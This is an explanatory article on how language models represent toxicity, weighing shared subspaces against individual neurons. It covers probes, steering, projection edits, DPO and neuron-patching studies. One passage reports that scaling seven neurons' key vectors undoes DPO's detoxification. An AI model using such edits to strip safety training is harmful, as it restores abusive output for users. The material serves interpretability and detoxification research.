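# Is toxicity in language models carried by one shared subspace or by local features?

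## What would it mean for toxicity to be global or local inside a model?

In research on language models, toxicity means rude, abusive or hateful text, and most studies count text as toxic if a named classifier scores it that way. Models learn toxicity from the web text in their training data, and they can produce it even when the user isn't abusive. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gave five models of the time the opening halves of web sentences, using openings that scored as non-toxic, and generated 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was between 44% and 60%, depending on the model.

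Developers mostly deal with toxic output by filtering it or training the model further. Some researchers instead look for the parts of the network that produce abusive text, hoping to edit them. The right edit depends on how the model represents toxicity. If a few internal directions carry it throughout the model, an engineer can find them once and delete them from the weights. If it comes from many features that each matter only in some layers or for some prompts, a single deletion will miss most of them, so the edit has to vary with the layer or the prompt.

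Published work supports both the global and the local view. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, conclude that a model's layers share one toxic subspace, which their method GLOSS removes from many layers at once. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) traces toxicity in the model Qwen-2.5 to particular neurons in particular layers, and recommends intervening layer by layer rather than changing the whole model. It is hard to tell how far these results conflict, because "shared" has at least four meanings in this literature and the experiments used to show that toxicity is shared vary a lot in what they can establish.

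### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called the FFN or MLP), which processes one token at a time. Both blocks take the stream as input and add their output back to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and everything earlier blocks have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output embedding matrix E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next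 token.

Elhage and colleagues write that information added to the residual stream stays in its subspace unless a later layer deletes it. This is the main reason to think toxicity could be global, because what layer 10 writes may still be in the same subspace at layer 20. But they also note that the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, so different layers can use separate subspaces and never interact. The architecture allows either arrangement, and we can only find out which one training produced by measuring trained models.

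Most of the search for toxicity has concentrated on the feed-forward blocks. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of such a block as a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the block. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, both fixed, so only its coefficient mᵢ changes with the input. The dot product of kᵢ and x measures how well the input matches the neuron's pattern, and the nonlinear function f turns that match into mᵢ. The neuron then adds vᵢ multiplied by mᵢ to the stream. If mᵢ is negative, this pushes the stream in the direction opposite to vᵢ. In newer models such as Qwen3, the coefficient is a product of two input-dependent terms, but Duan and colleagues show that the block's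 output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

GPT-2 Medium, a small 2019 model that much of this research relies on, has 24 layers with 4,096 value vectors each. That makes 98,304 vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so they can't all point in unrelated directions, and many different combinations of neurons can add up to the same vector.

This is why researchers often work with directions and subspaces instead of neurons. A direction is a vector whose length is ignored. Several directions span a subspace, as two arrows pointing different ways on a table span the tabletop. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a modest value can be far from what chance would produce.

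One of two common ways to find a toxic direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used the 561,808 labelled comments of the Jigsaw dataset to train a linear probe to separate toxic comments from the rest. The probe's input was GPT-2 Medium's last-layer residual stream, averaged over all the tokens of a comment. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and its weight vector is a toxic direction.

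The other way is singular value decomposition (SVD). A researcher runs matched toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, subtracts the activations pair by pair and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix. SVD factorises this matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for, and the top few span a candidate toxic subspace. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProFS, a method that does this separately in each layer it edits.

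One can interpret a direction u by vocabulary projection, which means computing Eu, its dot product with every row of the output embedding matrix, and looking at the tokens with the highest scores. Geva and colleagues tested this by asking graduate students to find patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled value vectors. In GPT-2, the students could assign 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a second model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The method therefore picks up real patterns, but most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted none, and random vectors sometimes looked meaningful. It also ignores how later layers may transform a vector from an early layer before it reaches the output.

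### Four meanings of "shared"

A toxic subspace can be shared across layers, prompts, kinds of toxicity or languages, and each kind of sharing has its own test.

| Shared across | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Directions estimated in separate layers fall into the same small subspace; a direction from one layer has the same effect in another | The directions turn from layer to layer; an edit built in one layer fails elsewhere |
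| Prompts | A subspace estimated on some prompts lowers toxicity on prompts of a different sort | The direction that matters changes with the prompt |
| Kinds of toxicity | Removing what insults have in common also reduces threats and veiled hate | Each kind has its own direction, and removing one leaves the others intact |
| Languages | A subspace found in English lowers toxicity in Korean or Arabic | The effect stays in the language that supplied the examples |

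*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) compares toxicity probes from different layers and reports cosines below 0.5 for most pairs, with the weakest agreement in the early layers. It concludes that no single direction can describe toxicity through the full depth of the model. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a shared subspace, since even two perpendicular directions lie in one plane. The claim for a global subspace is usually that several directions, not all present in every layer, together span one space. This claim becomes trivial if the space can have as many dimensions as there are directions. One direction from each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, for example, will always fit in a 24-dimensional subspace, however unrelated the directions are. A shared subspace is therefore a finding only if it has clearly fewer dimensions than the number of directions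 used to build it, or if it works in layers that contributed none of them.

A similar problem arises with prompts. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) builds a toxicity subspace from a model's continuations of 2,000 prompts, each with a toxicity score above 0.5. It labels a token as toxic if masking it sufficiently lowers the classifier's score for the whole continuation, and it pools the final-layer states of all the tokens. Pooling this way always yields one subspace, whether or not the model's internal states have anything in common across prompts. Only results on prompts unlike those in the pool can show that they do.

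One question is whether different kinds of toxicity share a component inside the model or are separate features grouped under one name. Lee and colleagues applied SVD to the 128 value vectors in GPT-2 Medium closest to their probe. The top tokens of the first direction were mostly swearwords and insults, and those of the second were sexual vocabulary. Someone could remove both directions and say they had deleted "the toxic subspace", but even if this worked, it would not show that insults and sexual language depend on a shared component.

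Some direct evidence on whether languages share toxicity features comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few learned features from a large dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists the features most associated with toxicity in each language and measures the overlap between two lists as the number of features on both divided by the number on either. The overlap is much larger between related languages, especially European ones, than between distant ones, and it is largest in the middle layers.

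That comparison varies the language but keeps the layer fixed, so it doesn't show whether layers 10 and 20 use the same features. These senses of "global" are independent, so the word is ambiguous unless the writer says what toxicity is shared across. For example, a model could represent insults along one direction and threats along another, and use the same two directions in every layer. Its toxicity would be shared across layers, but editing a subspace estimated from insults alone would not affect threats. Another model could represent all abuse, in all languages, along one direction at layer 5 and an unrelated direction at layer 20. Its toxicity would be shared across languages and kinds of abuse, but an edit that used the layer-5 direction at layer 20 would fail completely.

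### Reading, pushing and removing

Whichever sense is meant, the evidence can take three forms. A probe may detect toxicity in the activations, adding a direction to the activations may change the output, or removing a direction may change the output. Papers often move between these forms of evidence without distinguishing them, although each supports a quite different conclusion.

Reading toxicity from a model's activations with a probe gives the weakest evidence. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well just by memorising which words occur, and that the model may not use the information a probe finds. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe's confidence back through the network and finds that it rests largely on two features in the earliest layer, which respond to derogatory words. In a separate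 test, one of these features also appeared in 87 of 100 film-review prompts, about equally strongly for good and bad reviews, so it may not be specific to abuse. The signal from these early features stays stable through the residual stream, so a probe can detect a slur in the input at every layer even if no layer uses it to produce toxic text. Accurate probes at all depths are therefore poor evidence for a global mechanism.

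Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses, though for truthfulness, not toxicity. They broke a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features and compared the features the probe weighted most with the features that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. The two lists had only about 12% in common. Deleting features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

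Pushing means adding a multiple of a direction d to the stream, h′ = h + αd, and watching what the model writes. Lee and colleagues pushed GPT-2 Medium away from toxicity by subtracting a multiple of their probe direction in the last layer. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and general language modelling got slightly worse. This shows that the direction has some influence on the output, but not that the model uses it without intervention. By the vocabulary arithmetic of Geva and colleagues, and ignoring normalisation, adding αd just before the output multiplies the relative probability of each token w by exp(α e·d), where e is that token's row in E. Pushing along any direction that lines up with the rows for swearwords will therefore raise or lower swearing, even if no neuron writes along that direction.

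The direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes for various concepts to the directions with the most influence on later computation. Median accuracy drops from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improves by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with Mistral and Qwen in between. An ordinary probe therefore puts some of its weight on directions that have little effect on later computation. Steering experiments also need a control, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that determines a model's output language, compares each push with random vectors of the same length.

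Removing a direction comes closest to testing whether the model depends on it. If toxicity falls, the model otherwise works as before, and removing random directions has no such effect, then the direction probably contributed to the toxicity. If toxicity doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be able to produce the same words in other ways.

Reading a property from a model, steering it and erasing it can give different results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studies the failures of language models on medical tasks. Information about the failure was readable, and erasing that information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, but steering with fixed pushes did not correct the failure. The paper also cites a case of the reverse, in which steering worked where a probe could not read the property.

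### Projecting out a direction, with numbers

The standard way to remove a direction is projection. Suppose activations have three dimensions and the toxic direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The matrix that picks out the part of any vector along v is

P = vvᵀ, with rows (0.36, 0.48, 0), (0.48, 0.64, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

Take the activation h = (2, 1, 3). Its dot product with v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so its toxic part is Ph = 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting that part gives

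(I − P)h = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3),

where I is the identity matrix. The dot product of the result with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing is left along v, and the third coordinate has not changed.

A push subtracts the same vector from every activation. Subtracting 2v would give the same answer as projection for this h, but it would move an activation with no toxic part to −2 along v, a value the model may never produce on its own. Projection leaves such an activation unchanged. For a subspace with several perpendicular unit directions, P is the sum of the vvᵀ matrices, one for each direction.

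One can apply the same operation to the weights. Replacing a feed-forward block's output matrix W with (I − P)W removes the v-component from every value vector, so no combination of coefficients can make that block write along v. ProFS and GLOSS both do this. The edit is made once and adds no computation when the model runs. Attention blocks and token embeddings can still contribute along v, so this is a weaker intervention than projecting the whole residual stream.

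Suppose an engineer removes v from every layer, but in some later layer toxicity runs along another unit direction w. Projecting out v leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the component along w, where c is the cosine between the two. With w = (0, 1, 0) the cosine is 0.8, and 36% of the toxic component survives. With a cosine of 0.5, 75% survives. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reports cosines below 0.5, but for directions found by probes, which may not be the directions that models use. If they are, removing one layer's direction would leave at least three quarters of the toxic component in most other layers. Removing a subspace of several directions could eliminate much more of it.

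### The usual test

Most experiments that compare such edits use some version of the same test, with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. To build this dataset, Gehman and colleagues sampled 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each of four toxicity ranges, and split each sentence in half to get a prompt and a continuation. They scored the text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier whose developers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a conversation. For 1,225 of the prompts, each of the five unmodified models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were themselves abusive, but others looked innocent and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". Later papers use a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts.

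The model continues each prompt, and a classifier scores the continuation. Lee and colleagues used Perspective API. Uppaal and colleagues and Duan and colleagues used Detoxify, an open-source classifier based on data from three Jigsaw competitions on toxic comments. The original benchmark let models generate up to 20 tokens, whereas Duan and colleagues scored only the first 10. Papers usually report the average score over all prompts, either between 0 and 1 or as a percentage.

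A low toxicity score alone means little, because a broken model doesn't insult anyone. So the test also measures perplexity, normally on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where t is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token in light of the ones before it. A value of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Uppaal and colleagues give a good example of why both numbers are necessary. Their edit brought GPT-2 Medium's toxicity down from 48% to 26.83%, while perplexity rose from 29.70 to 32.50. A variant that also removed the direction associated with commas, articles and other frequent tokens got toxicity down to 9.91%, which looks far better until one sees the perplexity of 94.89 and the gibberish that the model produced.

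Scores from different papers are not comparable, so only differences within one paper are strong evidence. For the same unedited GPT-2 Medium on WikiText-2, Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 21.7 and Uppaal and colleagues report 29.70. Their toxicity scores also come from different classifiers.

The test is also narrow compared with the four meanings of "shared". It uses short continuations of English web sentences, which were selected because models from 2018 to 2020 continued them abusively. If an edit passes, we learn nothing about its effect in other languages and little about its effect on unusual prompts. We may also learn little about veiled abuse, because automatic classifiers rely heavily on swearwords. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective API had 88% agreement with their own judgments on human-written web text but 80% on text by GPT-2, which is closer to what the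 test scores.

The evaluation is also partly circular. Lee and colleagues trained their probe on Jigsaw comments and used it to generate the toxic halves of their sentence pairs. Uppaal and colleagues extracted their toxic subspace from those same pairs, then scored the edited model with Detoxify, which was also trained on Jigsaw data. Using closely related labels both to choose the subspace and to score its removal probably overstates the drop in toxicity, though it doesn't mean the drop is unreal.

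## Can toxicity be pinned on individual neurons?

Silencing a small number of feed-forward neurons does not remove most of the toxicity in the models that researchers have tested. This is evidence against the most local account of toxicity, which is that a few such neurons produce it. If a few hundred value vectors carried the abusive content, an engineer could switch off their neurons and leave the rest of the model alone. The reasons this fails also bear on whether a toxic subspace would be a better explanation.

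### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium

Most later work on toxic neurons builds on experiments by Lee and colleagues, who took the 128 value vectors in GPT-2 Medium with the highest cosine similarity to their probe and projected them into the vocabulary. The top tokens of neuron 770 in layer 19 are mostly swearwords, along with "garbage" and "trash". A neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and another in layer 19 promotes sexual terms. So the vectors closest to a single probe direction promote quite different kinds of abuse.

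To check that these vectors affect what the model writes, Lee and colleagues subtracted them in the last layer, as they had done with the probe. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the first SVD direction of the 128 vectors lowered it to 0.268, not far from the probe's 0.245. They scaled each vector so that perplexity was about the same in each case, between 23.3 and 23.6.

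The experiment on neuron 770 subtracts the same vector from every activation, along a direction stored in that neuron's weights. It does this whether or not the neuron was active, so it also cancels whatever other neurons and attention blocks have written in that direction. Because the experiment never switches the neuron off, it is decent evidence that the direction matters for toxicity, but very little evidence that the neuron itself causes a third of GPT-2's toxicity.

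### DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place

The same paper asked what happens to these vectors when developers train a model to be less toxic. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt w with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|w) / π₀(y₊|w)] − β log [π(y₋|w) / π₀(y₋|w)] ),

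where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred response more likely than the original model did, or the rejected response less likely. Because the loss depends only on ratios to the original model, training has little reason to change anything else.

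Lee and colleagues made 24,576 training pairs by continuing each Wikipedia sentence twice, once normally and once with a method that uses the probe to steer the text towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, lower than with any of the subtractions, and perplexity was 23.34.

The weights had hardly changed, with every parameter keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their coefficients had fallen. Small changes across the earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift of the residual stream away from the key vectors of the toxic neurons. At layer 19, the shift was similar for all prompts, and neuron 770 was active far less often after it. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic vectors instead of removing them.

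Most of the value vectors in the layers before layer 19 had moved in the direction opposite to the shift they helped cause. They could still contribute to it because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative coefficient. Multiplying by that coefficient reverses the direction of each small change, and thousands of these changes add up.

If the toxic vectors are still in the model, it should be possible to bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of the seven neurons closest to the probe by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and perplexity stayed at 23.30. They say this happens because larger keys enlarge the region of activation space in which the toxic neurons are active. That doesn't quite follow from their definition of the region as the set of streams that give a neuron a positive coefficient.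 Ignoring bias terms, multiplying a key by ten can't change the sign of its dot product with the stream, so the region stays the same and only the size of the coefficient grows.

The experiment shows that amplifying seven neurons about tenfold is enough to make the model toxic again. It doesn't show how the model became less toxic in the first place, and quieting those neurons turns out to explain little of that change.

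### How much of DPO's effect toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation with activation patching, which copies selected activations from one version of a model into another. They trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO on the pairs from the earlier paper. They then set the coefficients of the toxic neurons in each original model to their average values after DPO, and changed nothing else. If DPO works by making toxic neurons less active, this should reproduce most of its effect.

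They chose toxic neurons in two ways. The larger set contained the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were closest to that model's probe. The smaller set contained only neurons with at least one top-ten token that GPT-4o judged toxic, which left 59 in GPT-2, 14 in Mistral, 7 in Llama and 3 in Gemma. Patching the larger set reproduced 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Patching the smaller set reproduced 19.7% in GPT-2 and less than 2% in the other three.

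So the neuron account best fits GPT-2 Medium, the model on which it was built. But even in the newer models, the 256 toxic neurons' share of the effect is many times their share of the feed-forward neurons, which is only 0.26% in GPT-2 and 0.06% in Llama. They are unusually important individually, but there are too few of them to account for most of what DPO does.

Duan and colleagues ran a simpler test that doesn't involve DPO. They ranked the value vectors of GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B by similarity to a probe and, during generation, multiplied the coefficients of the top-ranked ones by factors from 0.8 down to 0. Setting the 500 most toxic vectors to zero lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. Patching 256 neurons in GPT-2 had also lowered the score by 0.08, from 0.545 to 0.465. The agreement is reassuring because both groups scored toxicity with Detoxify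 on the same challenge prompts.

Duan and colleagues conclude that the model can reconstruct toxic content from linear combinations of the remaining non-toxic vectors. This is possible, but they didn't observe any reconstruction. The small drop in toxicity is also what we would expect if many components had each contributed a little all along and none compensated for the deletion. The 500 deleted vectors are about half a percent of the total in GPT-2, and the vector ranked 501st is presumably not much less toxic than the one ranked 500th. The attention blocks can also copy abusive content from the prompt without these neurons.

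### Why the signs matter

A value vector that points away from toxicity pushes the model towards it whenever its coefficient is negative.

Duan and colleagues show this by projecting the same vectors into the vocabulary with both signs. The top tokens for neuron 1882 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium include "stabilized" and "helps" when its coefficient is positive, and "maniac" and several swearwords when it is negative. In Qwen3, a neuron in layer 20 promotes meaningless word fragments with a positive coefficient and strong swearing with a negative one. Conversely, the toxic vectors promote harmless tokens when their sign is negative.

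Duan and colleagues label both of the neurons that flip to swearing "non-toxic", which is a bit misleading because it suggests they are neutral. The label refers to the vectors with the lowest cosine similarity to the probe, and the lowest values are negative. These vectors point away from the toxic direction more strongly than any others, so it makes sense that they become toxic when reversed. Yang and colleagues picked out the same neuron 1882 as the most "anti-toxic" in GPT-2, which is a better description.

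A small example shows how far labels can mislead. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the toxic direction is t = (1, 0). Take two value vectors,

a = (0.2, 1) and b = (−0.2, 1).

The cosine of a with t is about 0.2 and that of b is about −0.2, so a researcher who looks for vectors with a high cosine would label both as non-toxic. If both neurons have a coefficient of 1, their sum is

a + b = (0, 2),

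which has no toxic component. If b's coefficient is −1 instead, the result is

a − b = (0.4, 0),

which points exactly along t. The parts of a and b that have nothing to do with toxicity cancel, and only the toxic part is left. Deleting every vector that lies close to t would leave a and b in the model, so this combination would still be available.

In this example, the result has a toxic component of 0.4, of which a contributes 0.2 and b contributes −1 × −0.2 = 0.2. Components along a fixed direction add up, so vectors exactly perpendicular to t cannot produce anything along t, whatever their coefficients. Vectors labelled non-toxic can produce toxic output only because they still have small components along t, and these can add up to a large total. A thousand neurons with a cosine of 0.03, which is no more than chance level in GPT-2 Medium, contribute as much along t as a hundred neurons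 with a cosine of 0.3, if all the vectors have the same length and the coefficients have equal size and the right signs.

Negative coefficients matter more in some architectures than in others. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-2 Medium's feed-forward neurons have a negative average coefficient, but the model's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so each adds little. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral, about half the coefficients are negative. In these models the coefficient is a product of two terms, one of which can take any negative value, so a vector reversed by a negative coefficient can contribute as strongly as one that isn't.

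Duan and colleagues also changed coefficients on a large scale. Multiplying the positive coefficients of toxic vectors by ten quickly raised toxicity, and doing the same to the anti-toxic vectors lowered it in Qwen3. Reversing the signs so that the neurons pushed away from the probe direction reduced Qwen3's toxicity almost to zero. This result is hard to interpret from the toxicity score alone, because reversing so many coefficients could easily break the model.

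### Four groups of neurons, or one direction

Signs explain most of what the toxic neurons left unexplained in DPO. For each neuron, Yang and colleagues computed how much its contribution along the probe direction changed:

Δᵢ = (mᵢ vᵢ − mᵢ′ vᵢ′) · w / ‖w‖,

where w is the probe, mᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's average coefficient and value vector before DPO, and the primed symbols are the same quantities afterwards. A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron writes less toxicity than it did. They took all the neurons with a positive Δᵢ and divided them into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from the probe and whether the coefficient was positive or negative before training.

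Two of the groups wrote towards toxicity in the original model: neurons with a toxic vector and a positive coefficient, which the earlier work had studied, and neurons with an anti-toxic vector and a negative coefficient, which it had missed. The other two groups already wrote away from toxicity, and DPO made them do so more strongly. The table shows the toxicity scores Yang and colleagues obtained by patching the groups one after another.

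| Edit | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patch the 256 neurons closest to the probe | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patch the group with toxic vectors and positive coefficients | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Also patch anti-toxic vectors with negative coefficients | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
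| Patch all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

In GPT-2, patching the first two groups together brings toxicity very close to its level after DPO. Patching all four groups makes toxicity lower than after DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly higher in Llama and Gemma. Perplexity barely changes, but the patched models score somewhat lower on a second measure of language quality, which compares their continuations of Wikipedia sentences with the real ones. In GPT-2, this score falls from 0.193 to 0.170 with patching, while after DPO it is 0.195.

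The effects in the table aren't additive. In Mistral, patching the first group of about 70,000 neurons lowers toxicity by 0.005, while patching just 256 neurons lowers it by 0.052. Percentages such as "16.5% of DPO's effect" therefore describe the result of one particular patch and can't be added together as shares of a total.

It is also doubtful that the four groups are real units inside the model. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons have a positive Δᵢ, depending on the model, and the rest have a negative one. Yang and colleagues found essentially no correlation (at most 0.004) between how much a neuron's coefficient changed and how toxic its value vector is, and they describe the changes as largely random. In any set of nearly random changes, about half will reduce the component along the probe direction w by chance. Patching only that half pushes the stream away from w by construction,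 which is probably why it can beat DPO itself. Patching the other half pushes the stream towards w, which in GPT-2 raised toxicity to 0.853 and greatly increased perplexity.

I think these patches show that the direction has a causal effect, and that the model can move along it through almost any large collection of neurons. A follow-up experiment in the same paper supports this. Yang and colleagues took 55% of the neurons in an original model and changed each coefficient by 1%, choosing the sign that would reduce its component along the probe. This edit needs no information from DPO. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, as low as after DPO or lower in all four models, although the Wikipedia measure again got worse. Picking the least active neurons instead of those closest to the probe also worked, though less well in most models. If the choice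 of neurons hardly matters, the relevant object is the direction they jointly move along.

That direction may be quite shallow. In another variant, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the average embedding of five swearwords minus the average embedding of five friendly words such as "hello" and "thanks". The same edit brought toxicity down to 0.282, 0.318, 0.250 and 0.239 respectively. A direction built from ten words produced most of the effect, so much of the toxicity measured in these experiments could be a preference for swearing that the model expresses close to its output.

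Yang and colleagues considered whether a subspace would describe toxicity better than a single direction. They applied SVD to the 128 most toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium, as Lee's group had done, and kept three components. The top tokens of the first were strong swearwords, those of the second milder insults, and those of the third sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of the three directions and away from another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons had reduced toxicity along one direction while increasing it along another. Because of these mixed effects, they could not sort neurons into coherent groups, so they went back to the single probe.

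These percentages are what chance would produce, so they are not evidence that toxicity is internally contradictory. If a vector's sign on each of three perpendicular directions were an independent coin flip, all three signs would agree in 2 of 8 cases and conflict in the other 75%. The result shows that a typical neuron has no consistent relation to the three directions, but it doesn't show whether the directions form a useful subspace. Signs are also a poor way to classify neurons in more than one dimension, because the sign of an SVD direction is arbitrary. For removing a subspace, the relevant measure is how much of a vector lies inside it.

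The SVD can't establish a shared subspace either. Yang and colleagues selected the vectors for being close to one probe, so the vectors were bound to have a component in common. Their report that adding more than 128 vectors does not significantly enlarge the space therefore doesn't show that toxic neurons throughout GPT-2 write into the same few dimensions.

### Neurons chosen by what they respond to

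*Whispering Experts* (2024) identifies toxic neurons by their activations, which show what a neuron responds to, rather than by their value vectors, which show what it writes. It builds on an earlier method that treats every neuron as a classifier. A researcher runs labelled toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, records each neuron's highest activation on any token in a sentence, and measures how well that number separates the two classes. Neurons that separate them well are called "experts" for toxicity.

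The earlier method ranked neurons by average precision and intervened on a fixed number of them. *Whispering Experts* introduced AurA, which instead uses the AUROC, the probability that a random toxic sentence activates the neuron more strongly than a random non-toxic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AurA reduces each expert's activation by a fraction equal to its Gini coefficient, 2 × AUROC − 1, so a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 loses half its activation and one with 0.51 loses 2%. Users don't have to choose how many neurons to edit or how strongly.

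Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, argue that such experts are unreliable. They measured the AUROC of individual neurons in several models, using the Jigsaw comments for English and forum posts from the ToxiCN dataset for Chinese. The averages were close to chance, at 0.547 for English and 0.569 for Chinese. Small changes to the AUROC threshold also greatly changed which neurons counted as experts. In Llama-3.1, 18.6% of neurons scored above 0.50, but only 7.1% scored above 0.55. In BERT, an older model that doesn't generate text, the share fell from 11.1% to 3.7%.

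This shows that most neurons are poor detectors of toxicity, but the average could be near chance even if a few neurons were excellent experts. Sensitivity to the threshold would be a serious problem for a method that switches off every expert, but it matters much less for AurA, which barely changes neurons just above 0.50.

If most neurons were random, about half would score above 0.50, but in every model far fewer do. Many neurons must therefore respond less strongly to toxic sentences than to harmless ones, and an AUROC of 0.4 is as informative as one of 0.6, with the sign reversed. Text length may partly explain the low scores. A longer comment gives a neuron more chances to reach a high maximum activation, so if the toxic comments were shorter on average, scores would fall below 0.5 for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

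Shaik and colleagues describe neuron-level indicators as unstable across contexts and languages, but their experiments don't really test that. They used one group of models for English and mostly Chinese-trained counterparts for Chinese, and they did not compare the toxic neurons found with two datasets in the same model. A direct test would be to identify one model's toxic neurons with two separate collections of comments and count how many appear in both. That overlap would have to be high for toxicity to be pinned on individual neurons.

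Switching off expert neurons can destroy a model's ability to produce language. In LLaMA-2, setting their activations to zero cut the toxicity rate from 11.13% to zero but raised perplexity from 6.23 to over 43,000. AurA did much better when Shaik and colleagues re-ran it as a baseline. It lowered toxicity from 9.74% to 2.91% in Falcon-7B and from 11.13% to 2.83% in MPT-7B, while raising perplexity by about 14% and 13%. In LLaMA-2 it removed about two thirds of the toxicity, but perplexity tripled. In GPT-2 XL it had almost no effect.

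AurA succeeds where removing 500 neurons achieves little, but it is a much broader edit. It dampens every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, which is between 11% and 23% of all neurons in the models for which Shaik and colleagues give figures. Its successes therefore don't show that toxicity is local, even though it edits individual neurons. AurA can succeed for the same reason that small changes to half the network moved the stream along a probe direction in the earlier experiments.

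### EigenShift and the last layer

Shaik and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to expert neurons. A neuron that responds to insults may be there to recognise them, which a model must do to handle them properly. Dampening that neuron could make the model worse at understanding abuse without stopping it from writing abuse. Their alternative, EigenShift, edits the output matrix rather than individual neurons. This matrix is the last step before the model chooses a token.

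The method begins with the singular value decomposition of that matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of final hidden states, each with a singular value σᵢ that measures how strongly it affects the token scores. Shaik and colleagues generate text from the model, use a classifier to mark toxic tokens, and collect the hidden state h just before each token. For each direction vᵢ, they subtract the average of vᵢ·h before non-toxic tokens from the average before toxic ones. They select the k directions with the largest differences and multiply their singular values by a factor α below 1.

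This is closer to projection than it looks. If P is the projection onto the selected directions, the edited matrix is

W′ = W(I − (1 − α)P).

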